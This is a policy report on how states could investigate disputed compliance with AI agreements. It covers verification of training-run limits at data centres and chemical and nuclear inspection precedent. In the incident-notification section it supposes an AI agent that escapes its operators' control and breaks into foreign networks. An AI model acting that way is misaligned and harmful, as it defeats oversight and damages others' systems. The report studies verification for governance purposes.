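# Institutional Options for Investigating Disputed Compliance with AI Agreements

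## AI agreements, compliance disputes and the four ways to investigate them

An international agreement on artificial intelligence (AI) is a set of promises between states about how they will develop, use or report on the technology. A compliance dispute begins when one party accuses another of breaking one of these promises and the accused denies it. States could assign the investigation to a standing international agency, a United Nations procedure that any state can call on, a panel of experts appointed for the one case, or each other's inspectors.

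As of early December 2026, no binding AI agreement gives anyone a right to inspect. Practical experience of such investigations therefore comes from chemical, biological and nuclear arms control. For AI, there are only published proposals and limited diplomacy. The background below draws on those proposals and that diplomacy, and its example disputes are invented.

### From monitoring to response

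Writers on the subject often use "verification" for several activities. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, defines it as any process by which member states can assess each other's compliance. This covers both a satellite photographing a building site and an inspector opening a server rack. For disputes, it helps to separate four steps.

Monitoring is routine and goes on whether or not anyone suspects a violation. States exchange declarations, read sensors and use national technical means, which are their own satellites, signals interception and other remote sensing. Fact-finding starts from a particular allegation and establishes what happened. Ruling on a violation means applying the text of the agreement to those facts, a legal and political judgement that governments usually keep for themselves. Response is what the parties then do, from demanding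 correction to imposing sanctions or withdrawing from the agreement.

Suppose satellite monitoring detects a large new substation beside an undeclared warehouse. A team that enters the warehouse, counts 30,000 AI chips and checks whether they have power is doing fact-finding. The owner may accept the count but deny any breach, because the agreement covers only chips "in operation" and these were waiting for cooling equipment. Deciding whether he is right is a ruling, and cutting off his country's chip imports would be a response.

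Fact-finding, the subject here, is harder to separate from ruling on compliance in practice than on paper, because a team has to interpret the agreement to know what to count. Attribution, a finding about who was responsible, is a question of fact, but in chemical weapons cases governments have at times told investigators not to address it. It could matter a good deal with AI because private companies own much of the hardware, and a government might truthfully say that it did not know what one of them was doing.

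One practical reason to separate fact-finding from judging compliance is that an accused state has less cause to refuse entry to investigators who can only report facts than to those who can rule that it broke the agreement. However, a finding may lead to no action if the governments that have to rule on it disagree, which seems likely when the accused is one of the two leading AI powers.

### What states could fall out over

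Harack and colleagues sort possible AI agreements into five families: transferring knowledge, transferring resources, pooling resources, preparing for emergencies, and regulating development and deployment. They think states could verify the pooling of resources today. They judge that rules on what data centres compute can't be verified now but could be after about five years of serious effort, and they expect only limited verification of rules on AI-enabled weapons even then. Martin and Kelly (2026) sound more confident in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, arguing that outsiders can verify and independently audit constraints on frontier AI development. The two positions are compatible if the technical work is done first, but that work would not be finished in time for a dispute that broke out next year.

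The commitment that proposals discuss most is a limit on the size of training runs. A training run is the computation that sets or changes an AI model's parameters, and its size is the number of arithmetic steps it takes, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). One state might point to another's data centre that drew full power for four months and allege a single run above the limit. The accused state might reply that the chips were answering customers' queries, or that they did several separate runs, each within the limit. These activities may look much the same from outside the data centre. Harack and colleagues also assume, as a deliberately pessimistic starting point, that developers will be able to spread one run over many distant data centres with little loss of efficiency. In that case, the suspected site would hold only part of the evidence.

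Declarations of chips look easier to check, because chips are physical objects that someone can count. States might declare their stocks in H100-equivalents, a unit equal to the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip, or about 989 trillion half-precision operations a second. A dispute could arise if shipping records placed 40,000 H100-equivalents in a country whose declaration omitted them, and its government said that the buyer had resold them abroad. Rented chips are a further complication. In November the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres where Chinese firms can rent computing power, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). An agreement that did not specify whether the host or the tenant declares such chips would make a dispute likely, and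 investigators would need permission from a third country.

Bans on some kinds of research are harder to check. Suppose two states forbid work on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves, and one of them obtains a former employee's account of a secret programme in the other. The accused laboratory says its engineers only use AI to write ordinary software, as engineers elsewhere do. Investigators would have to rely on people, code and notebooks, and the forbidden experiments may need few chips. Harack and colleagues list the asymmetric burden of proof for negative claims as a general difficulty of AI verification. In this case, one authentic document could prove that the programme exists, but investigators could not fully prove that it doesn't, however many offices they searched without finding anything.

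The last commitment is incident notification, a promise to warn the other side when something goes seriously wrong. An AI agent might escape its operators' control, break into foreign networks and run there for days before anyone stops it. The victim's government traces it to a laboratory across the border and asks why it wasn't warned. The laboratory might not have known, or it might have known and thought the matter too small to report. Investigators could establish who knew what and when, but if the agreement didn't define "serious", they couldn't settle whether the incident qualified.

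### Where the United States and China stand

The one channel that Washington and Beijing have agreed on is in roughly that position. The two governments had already reached an agreement on AI in nuclear command and control in November 2024, which *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) cites as a base for wider military talks. The present dialogue dates from the Beijing summit of May 2026. China announced it as a formal outcome, while the United States at first issued no parallel statement, a mismatch that Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* treats as revealing. The first session took place in September, and Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, noted that President Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails at the time.

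President Xi then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. China's list of the results, published in China Military's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), includes a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange in November, and a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents. The White House announced the same two items but used the Trump administration's preferred term for AI, "super intelligence". Stan (2026) observed in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the White House fact sheet did not define an incident. Berkowitz (2026) wrote in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was also unclear what notice each side would give the other. The summit ended without a formal AI agreement, according to *Before the first AI crisis*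 (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026).

On 10 November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two sides also expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation and Xi called for human control of the technology (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). Trump nevertheless told reporters that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", but gave no details. Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, found only one line on the subject in China's official account, on preventing security risks and keeping AI "always under human control".

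Bessent added on 20 November that both leaders wanted a human involved in any major military operation. By late November, neither side had explained how even this narrower understanding would work, according to Udinmwen (2026) in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

None of these announcements includes a right to enter a site, question staff or demand records. The two governments have not agreed on a text that an investigator could check conduct against. If one accused the other, it could use its own intelligence, the incident channel and the press. The fourth Trump–Xi meeting of the year, due in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, could change this, but the American position gives little reason to expect an inspectorate. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, wrote after the September summit that dialogue must not drift "toward global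 governance".

On 28 July, leading figures from the major AI developers asked the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, amodo cites this request as an argument for verification technology. In September, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. Such a body would not necessarily have the power to investigate a state that denies an accusation.

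### The four options

The most fully drafted AI proposals rely on a treaty agency, a permanent international body created to implement an agreement. The best-known precedents are the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Such an agency already has its own staff, equipment and rules when a dispute arises, and its treaty may allow a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site at another party's request. For AI, this option exists only in proposals, notably the draft treaty that Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) wrote at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. It also requires the most from states, which would have to create and fund the agency before they knew whether they would need it.

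A UN mechanism would not need a permanent inspectorate. The precedent is the UN Secretary-General's Mechanism, which uses a roster of experts and laboratories to investigate alleged use of chemical or biological weapons. Any member state can bring an allegation. The precedent suggests an AI version, but there is no worked-out proposal for one. Its advantage is that a state could use it without waiting for the United States and China to build an agency. Its weakness is that AI has no general prohibition comparable to the ban on using poison gas.

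Ad hoc panels are cheaper still. The parties, or a body such as the UN Security Council, appoint a group of experts for one dispute or for a mandate that must be renewed. The case for using such panels for AI also rests on precedent from other fields. A panel can include exactly the specialists the case requires, but those appointing it must agree on its members, powers and budget during the dispute, when the accused party has a strong incentive to delay.

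Under reciprocal inspection, each party's officials have equal rights to inspect the other. The United States and the Soviet Union did this under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, which Harack and colleagues think new methods of verifying missiles helped make possible. AI proposals come close to this option but stop short of it. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, a paper with both Chinese and Western authors, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) examine ways to verify shared commitments through oversight, technical proofs and infrastructure, and say that mutually acceptable arrangements need further research and testing. *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), outlines a bilateral body whose tasks would include consultation and review after an incident. Such a joint review would be much less intrusive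 than an inspection of a data centre by a rival's officials.

### Speed, expertise, confidentiality and blocking power

Speed is the number of days from a formal allegation until the parties receive a written finding. The day the team enters the site should be noted separately, because it determines how much evidence is left. An operator can delete logs in minutes and copy a model to another country almost as fast, but moving thousands of chips requires trucks and takes much longer. A procedure that gets a team inside in five days and reports after 200 may therefore be better than one that takes 40 days to enter and 20 more to report.

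Expertise means the team's ability to answer the disputed question without relying on the accused party's engineers. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) draws the lesson for AI that governing bodies need strong technical expertise of their own to keep up with a fast-moving field. Independent experts may be hard to find because many of the people who have managed very large training runs work for the companies under suspicion or for their competitors. The test therefore has to cover who employs the experts as well as what they know.

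Confidentiality is about what an investigation reveals beyond the disputed point, and to whom. In a dispute over a training limit, that point may be a single number, but an inspector who reads the logs to find it could also learn how the model works, what data it was trained on and which military customers use it. Harack and colleagues call this the transparency-security tradeoff and regard it as the central political challenge for some AI agreements. Arms control partly addresses it through managed access, rules that let a site protect unrelated secrets while inspectors check the disputed point. An option does well on this criterion if it gives the accuser a reliable answer and reveals little else.

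Blocking power is the ability of a state, alone or with others, to stop an investigation from starting, entering a site or reporting. Each of these has to be checked separately, because a treaty may deny everyone a veto over the start and still require host consent, which is permission to enter from the state where the suspected site lies. The accused state can then keep inspectors out. Limits on the number of inspections can have a similar effect. *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026) recalls that in early 1963, during negotiations on a comprehensive nuclear test ban, the Americans wanted seven on-site inspections a year and the Soviets offered three. Under either quota, a state that had used up its inspections would have had to wait until the next year to investigate a new suspicion.

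## What investigators would have to establish at a suspected data centre

Suppose that state A accuses state B of an undeclared training run of 10^25 FLOP on 10,000 H100-equivalents, under an agreement that bans runs above 10^24 FLOP. The data centre is in B and is operated by a private company. B's government replies that the company used the chips to answer customers' queries and to train only small models, each within the limit. The alleged run has finished by the time A makes its formal accusation. This report uses this invented dispute to test all four options.

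The evidence on how to investigate it comes from AI proposals and laboratory experiments, and arms control serves only as a contrast.

The limit comes from the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, which would also require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. It is strict enough that, by their figures, two openly available models from 2025 would have exceeded it: DeepSeek-R1, at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and gpt-oss-120B, at about 5 × 10^24. Other drafts are looser. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals and finds a numerical ceiling in four, between 10^24 and 10^27 FLOP. Under the highest ceiling, the alleged run would at most have needed a licence.

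### How long the run would take

At full speed, 10,000 H100-equivalents can do about 9.9 × 10^18 operations a second. Training runs reach only part of this peak, because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other. At 40% utilisation the cluster does about 4 × 10^18 operations a second, which gives:

- 10^24 ÷ (4 × 10^18) = 250,000 seconds, or about 2.9 days, to reach the limit
- 10^25 ÷ (4 × 10^18) = 2,500,000 seconds, or about 29 days, to finish the run

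The 40% is an assumption, and at 30% the two times become 3.9 and 39 days. In both cases the breach comes early in the run. A team that arrived on the fifth day would be too late to prevent it but could still watch the run. A team that arrived after the run ended would have to reconstruct it from whatever evidence remained.

### Chips, cables and electricity

A team can separately check several claims in A's accusation: that the chips are at the site, that they are connected so they can work as one machine, that they carried out a single large training run on particular dates, and that somebody ordered that run.

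The presence of the chips is the easiest thing to check. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) sets out a procedure for American export-control inspections that would also suit an AI agreement. Before the visit, inspectors collect the inventory, the rack plan and the shipping records. On site, they compare the serial numbers of a random sample of chips with those lists, take photographs that record time and place, and report any discrepancies. Sampling saves a lot of work. If 1% of a data centre's 10,000 serial numbers were false, a random sample of 300 would include at least one false number about 95% of the time.

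Checking serial numbers is of little use without a reliable record of which chips should be at the site. Inspectors can also be deceived. In 2026 American prosecutors indicted three men linked to the server maker Super Micro over an alleged scheme to smuggle chips to China, in which non-working replicas stood in for the missing servers during an inspection. Avellar and Grunewald conclude that inspectors should test whether equipment works, examine labels for tampering and check the identity of the people showing them round.

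The type of chip also matters. MIRI, the institute behind the draft treaty, reports in its March 2026 *Summary* that the market for chips specialised for inference (running a finished model) is growing. These chips would probably be inefficient at the main phase of training, so a hall full of them would weaken A's case, though a determined state might still find a use for them.

The team would next examine the network. In a large training run the chips constantly exchange intermediate results, which requires very fast links, whereas a chip answering queries sends out little more than text. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, consider limits on these links especially promising. They describe groups of 128 chips with fast links inside each group and slow links to the outside, which could serve customers but could not efficiently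 join a larger run. If the team found the whole cluster divided in this way, and purchase records showed that the layout was old, A's account would be hard to believe. Fast links throughout would show only that the run was possible, since companies also build such networks for lawful training.

Electricity and cooling records can show when the site was active. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that a site of this size draws about 10 megawatts continuously. It needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which look odd beside a building of perhaps 2,000 square metres, and that may be how A noticed it in satellite images. Over 29 days, the site would use about 7,000 megawatt-hours, which should appear in the grid operator's records. A month of steady demand would rule out a claim that the chips were idle, but it wouldn't settle the dispute in the test case, because B says they were being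 used for something else.

### What the chips were doing

More detailed electrical measurements can distinguish training from other work. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) used 930 five-second recordings of one Nvidia H200 chip's power draw to separate training, inference and non-AI computing with 97% accuracy. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) instead used readings that Nvidia chips already produce, such as temperature and memory use. Its method identified training with 98.2% accuracy across nine chip models, but accuracy fell to 43–87% on the hardest disguised workloads.

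A third method checks whether a chip is doing the work its operator declared. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded the electrical pattern of permitted work on one H200 GPU and flagged anything that differed. The method caught at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained forbidden training, with one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

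These are strong results, but they would be of little use in the test case. Two of the three experiments used a single chip. Kimpson's method requires a trustworthy recording of the permitted work, and Rahman and Tajdari's requires readings that the operator cannot alter. The bigger problem is that the instruments must be in place during the run. Gargiulo and Kulp took ten million readings a second, while an ordinary electricity meter stores one every few minutes at best, so investigators could not recover the pattern later unless someone had already installed a probe.

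The total energy used is more likely to be on record, but it is less informative. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) estimates how much hidden computation a power record would leave possible, as a share of the machine's full capacity. For Nvidia A100 chips, the share was at least 41%, and 116% in the worst case. It can exceed 100% because chips work faster in some number formats than in others. The share fell to 5.9% under the strictest conditions considered, which included letting inspectors re-run the declared work.

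At full capacity, the cluster in the test case could do about 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP in 29 days. If the A100 figures applied to it, energy records alone could not rule out the hidden run of 10^25 FLOP that A alleges. Even the 5.9% figure would allow a hidden run of about 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP, which is still above the limit.

The team would therefore need records of the computation. The most useful are logs of which jobs ran on which chips, training logs, and checkpoints, which are copies of the model that developers save at intervals in case of a crash. A common rule of thumb estimates the computation used in a training run as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, the fragments of text from which the model learned. By this rule, a model with 100 billion parameters and 17 trillion tokens took about 10^25 FLOP to train. Investigators could get the number of parameters from a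 saved model, but they would need the logs or the training data to find the number of tokens.

B could also try to clear itself through what Scher and Thiergart call compute accounting. The company lists every job, and inspectors check the list, partly by re-running some jobs on computers that both sides trust. B then argues that the remaining chip-hours are too few for a forbidden run. In the test case, the disputed month contains about 7 million chip-hours and a run at the limit takes about 700,000, so B would have to account for more than 90% of the month's chip-hours.

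### Who ordered it

For this question, evidence from people matters more than evidence from machines. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) note in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that interviews are relatively simple and have precedents, but that their value depends on how well the people involved can lie. Whistleblower programmes similarly depend on how many people knew and how loyal they are. Budgets, contracts and internal messages could corroborate what staff say. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists search warrants and reviews of training code among 28 possible ways to check limits on research. A foreign team could use either only if the agreement, or B, gave it the power to do so.

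Baker and colleagues suggest requiring governments to report violations on their territory, which would help investigators judge whether a government backed a company's violation. A host government can reasonably be expected to notice a violation before foreign inspectors do, so its failure to report one could indicate complicity. This rule is useful for deciding whom to hold responsible, but a failure to report is weak evidence that the government was complicit, because its officials may not have known about the violation.

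### How long the evidence lasts

*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) ranks AI evidence by how quickly it disappears, from the contents of chip memory to records of a model's training. The paper addresses incidents such as a corrupted financial assistant, but most of its ranking also fits a treaty dispute. The table adds physical evidence and documents, and gives rough estimates of how long each type of evidence lasts.

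| Evidence | What it helps to establish | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Contents of chip memory | What is running now | Seconds or less |
| Job, training and network logs | What ran, and when | Until the operator overwrites or deletes them, which takes minutes |
| Saved models, code and training data | Size and purpose of the run | Years if left alone, but the operator can erase or copy them within hours |
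| Chips and cabling | Capacity of the cluster | Days or weeks, given the labour of moving them |
| Cooling plant and power lines | Scale of the site | Months or years |
| Utility, shipping and payment records | Dates, quantities and buyers | Often years, with copies at other firms |
| Staff recollections | What ran and who ordered it | Years, but memories fade and employers can apply pressure |

The accused party holds the evidence that could best settle the case. Dehghantanha and Homayoun describe a similar problem in ordinary incidents, where saved models and training data are the most stable evidence but usually stay with the developer. Logs have the further weakness that they exist only if someone chose to keep them.

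A saved model with 100 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, fills 200 gigabytes, which a single 100-gigabit-per-second connection can carry in under a minute. Copying the model leaves the original evidence intact and creates another copy that an insider could hand over. But if the company then deletes the original, the team has to look for the copy in another building or another country. An agreement could reduce this risk by requiring the accused state to preserve logs and models from the day of the accusation. The state might disobey, but the team could then at least report that records were missing.

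It would be safer to start keeping records before any dispute. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a device that would sit on every connection between a data centre and the outside world. It would compute a short digital fingerprint of all the traffic, while the operator kept the traffic itself. An auditor could later demand the data behind any fingerprint, and altered data would not match the fingerprint. If the operator had misreported one record in a thousand, a check of 3,200 random records would reveal it 96% of the time. Nobody has built the device, though its designers think a small team of engineers could produce a demonstration version in a few months. It would record only the data entering and leaving the building, so inspectors would still have to work out what happened inside.

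### Why sarin and enriched uranium are easier

AI chips leave no physical residue that shows what they were used for. A chip that has spent a month on forbidden training looks the same as one that has spent it answering users' questions. Chemical and nuclear inspectors, by contrast, can collect physical samples. Sarin has almost no lawful use, and it breaks down into compounds that a laboratory can identify in soil or blood. Enriched uranium has lawful uses, but a few particles wiped from a wall can reveal how far it was enriched.

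*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists nuclear inspection methods as material accounting, site visits, remote surveillance, environmental sampling and satellite imagery. All of these have some counterpart for AI except environmental sampling. The closest thing to a residue is the trained model, a file its owner can delete. Cankaya and colleagues add that computing power is far more dual-use than fissile material, so inspectors would spend much of their time among lawful commercial activities.

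In at least one respect, investigators in the older fields have the harder task. A flask of nerve agent fits in a bag, whereas 10,000 chips need a building with its own cooling plant. Koopmanschap and Barten find that sites of this size are still mostly detectable if nobody tries to conceal them, but that smaller sites are much harder to detect. The test case therefore involves close to the smallest site over which A could expect to start a dispute from satellite images alone.

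### What full access would leave open

Suppose that B opens every room and every file. Some doubts would remain, and several come from the agreement rather than the evidence.

One question is how to count the operations in a training run. An A100 chip can do twice as many operations a second in an 8-bit number format as in a 16-bit one, so any estimate based on hours of use depends on the format. The agreement would also have to specify whether to count all the operations that the chips executed or only those that the training method required. The first number is larger if the chips repeated calculations to save memory, as they sometimes do. These details could decide a case in which the run was only 20% above the limit, but they would matter little in the test case, where the alleged run is ten times the limit.

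Deciding what counts as one run is harder. B's company could fit ten runs of just under 10^24 FLOP into the same month, and together they would use almost as much computation as the run that A alleges. If each run continued training the model from the previous one, A would argue that all ten were a single run, and B would dispute it. The team could establish whether the runs were linked in this way, but whether they counted as one would depend on the text of the agreement. The draft treaty partly addresses this problem with a separate ceiling of 10^23 FLOP for further training of an existing model.

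The team might also fail to connect a model to the site. A file on B's servers could have come from somewhere else, and the cluster might have done only part of a run spread over several sites. Repeating a computation does not always show whether the cluster produced the model, because AI software can produce slightly different results from the same inputs.

If the search finds nothing, the team can report only how many chip-hours it has accounted for and which records are missing. It could give a level of confidence for each claim, as Dehghantanha and Homayoun recommend. For example, the team might have high confidence about the number of chips, moderate confidence about the dates and low confidence about what the government knew. Baker and colleagues suggest that states respond to ambiguous findings in steps, from requesting clarification to temporarily pausing the cluster.

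### The skills a team needs

These tasks call for an unusual mix of people. Hardware engineers have to recognise a fake server, and electrical and network engineers have to judge whether the site could have supported the run. At least one member should have managed a large training run, because logs that look complete to an outsider may have gaps that a practitioner would spot. Digital forensics specialists have to copy files in a way that will survive a challenge from B. The team also needs interviewers who speak the language, someone who can follow shipping and company records, and a statistician to choose the samples.

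Avellar and Grunewald think that language models could do much of the document review in export checks, which is the most tedious part of the work. Forensics looks like a tighter constraint. According to Dehghantanha and Homayoun, the investigation of AI systems lacks the mature tools, standards and trained investigators that exist for computer disks. A future inspectorate would therefore have to train people as well as recruit them.

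### What is feasible now

The verification studies agree that inspectors could already visit a data centre and count its chips. Scher and Thiergart wrote in November 2024 that such visits could begin immediately, but that the vast majority of the methods they examined would need years of research. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates physical inspection as "currently deployable", though labour-intensive. It also cites a judgement that the most demanding level of AI audit, which combines short-notice visits with hardware testing and monitoring for active deception, is not yet feasible. Inspecting a state that is trying to hide something would require that level of audit.

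Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of verification. Three are technical: security features inside AI chips, devices that intercept the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure physical signals such as power use. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence. They expect the layers based on people to provide some assurance with little preparation, but think it will probably remain possible to circumvent the technical layers until research and infrastructure advance substantially. They found a plausible answer to every implementation problem they identified, but many of the technologies do not exist yet or have not been tested against a serious attempt to defeat them.

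Harack and colleagues, in their report for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, say the main difficulty is making credible claims about computations, which other states cannot reliably observe from outside. In one of their solutions, states would install special-purpose verification hardware in data centres and build a separate data centre, checked by both sides, where inspectors could test the records without seeing the secrets in them. This is part of the work they expect to take about five years.

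Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful about the near term because they think greater access can often make up for missing technology. That is reasonable for routine monitoring between states that want the agreement to work, but in a dispute the accused state may refuse access. If the data centre in the test case had no monitoring equipment before the accusation, a team sent there now would have to rely on counting, documents and interviews.

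## Fact-finding by a treaty agency: the record of the chemical and nuclear inspectorates

No treaty agency for AI exists yet, so the evidence on how such agencies handle disputed accusations comes entirely from chemical and nuclear arms control. The OPCW and the IAEA both have permanent inspectors, access to specialised laboratories and a legal right to visit places that a state has left out of its declarations. No member of the chemical treaty has requested such a visit, and North Korea refused one under the nuclear treaty. Most of what the OPCW has established about disputed cases came from teams that its treaty doesn't mention.

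### A challenge inspection, hour by hour

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons. Its 193 members elect an Executive Council of 41, and a Director-General runs the professional staff, the Technical Secretariat. Under Article IX (*Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*), any member can request an inspection of any place on another member's territory, and the other member must allow it. Part X of the Verification Annex (*Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*) sets the timetable. Both texts are on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site.

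The accuser sends its request to the Council and the Director-General at the same time. The request must name the accused state, the point of entry, the treaty provision at issue and the grounds for suspicion, but the accuser can withhold the exact location until shortly before the team arrives. The Director-General acknowledges the request within an hour. The inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Council vote within 12 hours to stop it. The Director-General picks the team from staff inspectors already designated for this work, excluding nationals of both states.

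The treaty sets no fixed deadline for the journey, which must take the minimum time possible. After that, it sets exact limits, which for an undeclared site are as follows:

| Latest time | Step |
|---|---|
| 12 hours before arrival at the point of entry | The Director-General tells the accused state which site the team will inspect |
| 12 hours after arrival | The state starts recording every vehicle that leaves the site |
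| 24 hours after arrival | The state accepts the requested perimeter or proposes another |
| 36 hours after arrival | The team reaches the perimeter and takes over the monitoring of exits |
| 108 hours after arrival | The state gives access inside the perimeter |
| 84 hours after access begins | The inspection ends, unless the state agrees to extend it |
| 72 hours after the team's return to base | Preliminary report |
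| 20 days after the inspection | Draft final report goes to the inspected state for comment |
| 30 days after the inspection | Final report |

The accused state can keep the inspectors out for up to four and a half days after they land, and must then admit them for up to three and a half days. If each step took as long as the treaty allows, a preliminary report would be ready less than two weeks after the state learned which site was under suspicion, and the final report after about 39 days.

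Under the treaty, inspectors wait longest to enter undeclared sites, where a secret programme is most likely to be. Much of the delay is time allowed for negotiating the perimeter. The accusing state must draw this line at least 10 metres outside any building. If the accused state objects, it can propose a wider line, and the two sides can negotiate at the site for up to 72 hours. If they still disagree, the wider line stands, although the accused state must still give some access inside the original one. Entry is much quicker at most declared plants, where the team must reach the perimeter within 24 hours and the briefing before entry can last no more than three hours.

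While they wait, inspectors can photograph the exits, check departing vehicles and take air, soil and effluent samples in a 50-metre band outside the perimeter. They can't search people who leave, or their private cars. These rules suit a factory full of tanks and pipes. At a data centre, staff could easily delete logs in 108 hours, and an employee could walk out with a copy of a model in a pocket. Managed access also lets the site's staff log off computer systems to protect unrelated secrets, and in an AI dispute those systems would hold the evidence.

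The final report contains the facts and the team's assessment of how far the accused state cooperated. The Council then rules on whether that state broke the treaty and whether the accuser abused its right to request an inspection. If the accuser did, the Council can consider charging it for some of the cost.

### Why nobody has requested one

In nearly 30 years, no state has requested a challenge inspection. Yet Cuba has accused the United States of violations at its Guantanamo Bay base, and the United States has accused Iran, Russia and Syria. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argued for such a request, which its subtitle described as uncharted territory. Some officials and analysts warned early on that the procedure would lose its deterrent effect if nobody used it. Successive review conferences have told the OPCW's staff to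 maintain or improve their readiness for such inspections (OPCW 2025).

Governments rarely publish their reasons for not doing something, so any explanation is partly guesswork. Four explanations are common, and some fit the record better than others.

Fear of retaliation probably helps explain why the United States and Russia, which have many sensitive military sites, have not requested an inspection. A state that demands entry to a rival's laboratory can expect a demand to enter its own, and only a three-quarters vote of the Council would stop it. This explanation is less convincing for the dozens of members with few military secrets, none of which has made a request either. They may fear other kinds of retaliation, such as the loss of trade or aid, but that fear would also deter public accusations, which many of them have made.

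Fear of finding nothing fits the evidence better as an explanation for states' reluctance to request challenge inspections. An inspection that came up empty would embarrass the accuser and let the accused claim vindication, even if the material had left the day before. Something similar happened at Barzah, a research centre near Damascus. OPCW inspectors visited in November 2017 and reported no activity inconsistent with Syria's obligations. On 14 April 2018, a week after a chemical attack on the town of Douma, the United States, Britain and France bombed the centre, which they said was part of Syria's chemical weapons programme. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria* argues that the three governments should have requested a challenge inspection instead. There would have been just enough time, since an accused state must let inspectors in within five days of learning the location.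 But the governments had already concluded that Barzah served the weapons programme, and a second clean report would have made the strike harder to justify.

Members also have politically easier options than a challenge inspection. Article IX lets one member ask another for an explanation, which is due within 10 days, without making the request public. In October 2021, 45 states used this procedure to question Russia about the poisoning of the opposition politician Alexei Navalny. Russia replied within days, mostly with questions of its own. The 45 states were not satisfied, but none of them went on to request an inspection. States may try this procedure first because it is easier, but that doesn't explain why they stop there when it fails. In this case, part of the reason may be that a state requesting a challenge inspection must name a specific site. The poisoning was more than a year old,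 and it was far from clear which building inspectors should have visited.

Syria was different because the Council decision of September 2013 that set the terms of its disarmament already allowed inspectors to visit undeclared sites that a member state identified. A challenge inspection would have added political drama and a strict timetable, but little legal power.

The last explanation is protection by a great power. Russia alone could not have reached the majority needed to stop a challenge inspection of Syria, but it could make the result less useful by disputing the findings and vetoing action in the UN Security Council. An accuser that expects no response even to a damning report has little reason to take the other risks. This and the fear of finding nothing seem to be the main reasons challenge inspections have gone unused. Both would apply to an AI agreement, since the United States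 or China could veto Security Council action on a finding against itself.

### What the OPCW used in Syria instead

A UN mission investigated the 2013 sarin attack on Ghouta, outside Damascus. Syria joined the Convention later that year, and reports of chlorine attacks began within months. In April 2014 the Director-General set up the Fact-Finding Mission (FFM), a team of OPCW staff, to establish whether the attacks had happened. The FFM had no power to enter a site without Syria's agreement. It was also working in a war zone. In May 2014 attackers ambushed its convoy on the way to the town of Kafr Zeita, and it then did much of its work through interviews and samples collected outside the country.

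By mid-2023 the FFM had reported on 74 alleged incidents and concluded that chemical weapons had been used, or probably used, in 20 of them. In most of the others, it could not reach that conclusion on the available evidence. OPCW's *Progress in the Implementation of Decision C-SS-4/DEC.3* (2026) lists 16 more alleged incidents on which the staff had not yet reported by March 2026.

At first the OPCW could say whether an attack had taken place but not who was responsible, according to AFP's *Western powers seek condemnation of Syria over sarin attacks* (2020). A separate panel run with the UN, the Joint Investigative Mechanism, handled attribution until its mandate ran out in November 2017. On 27 June 2018 a special session of all OPCW members voted 82 to 24 to give the task to the organization's own staff. The resulting Investigation and Identification Team (IIT) began work in June 2019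 and has issued five reports on seven incidents.

| Attack | Report | Time since the attack | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ltamenah, 24, 25 and 30 March 2017 | April 2020 | 3 years | Syrian air force used sarin twice and chlorine once |
| Saraqib, 4 February 2018 | April 2021 | 3 years 2 months | Syrian air force used chlorine |
| Douma, 7 April 2018 | January 2023 | 4 years 9 months | Syrian air force used chlorine, killing 43 named people |
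| Marea, 1 September 2015 | February 2024 | 8 years 5 months | Islamic State used sulfur mustard |
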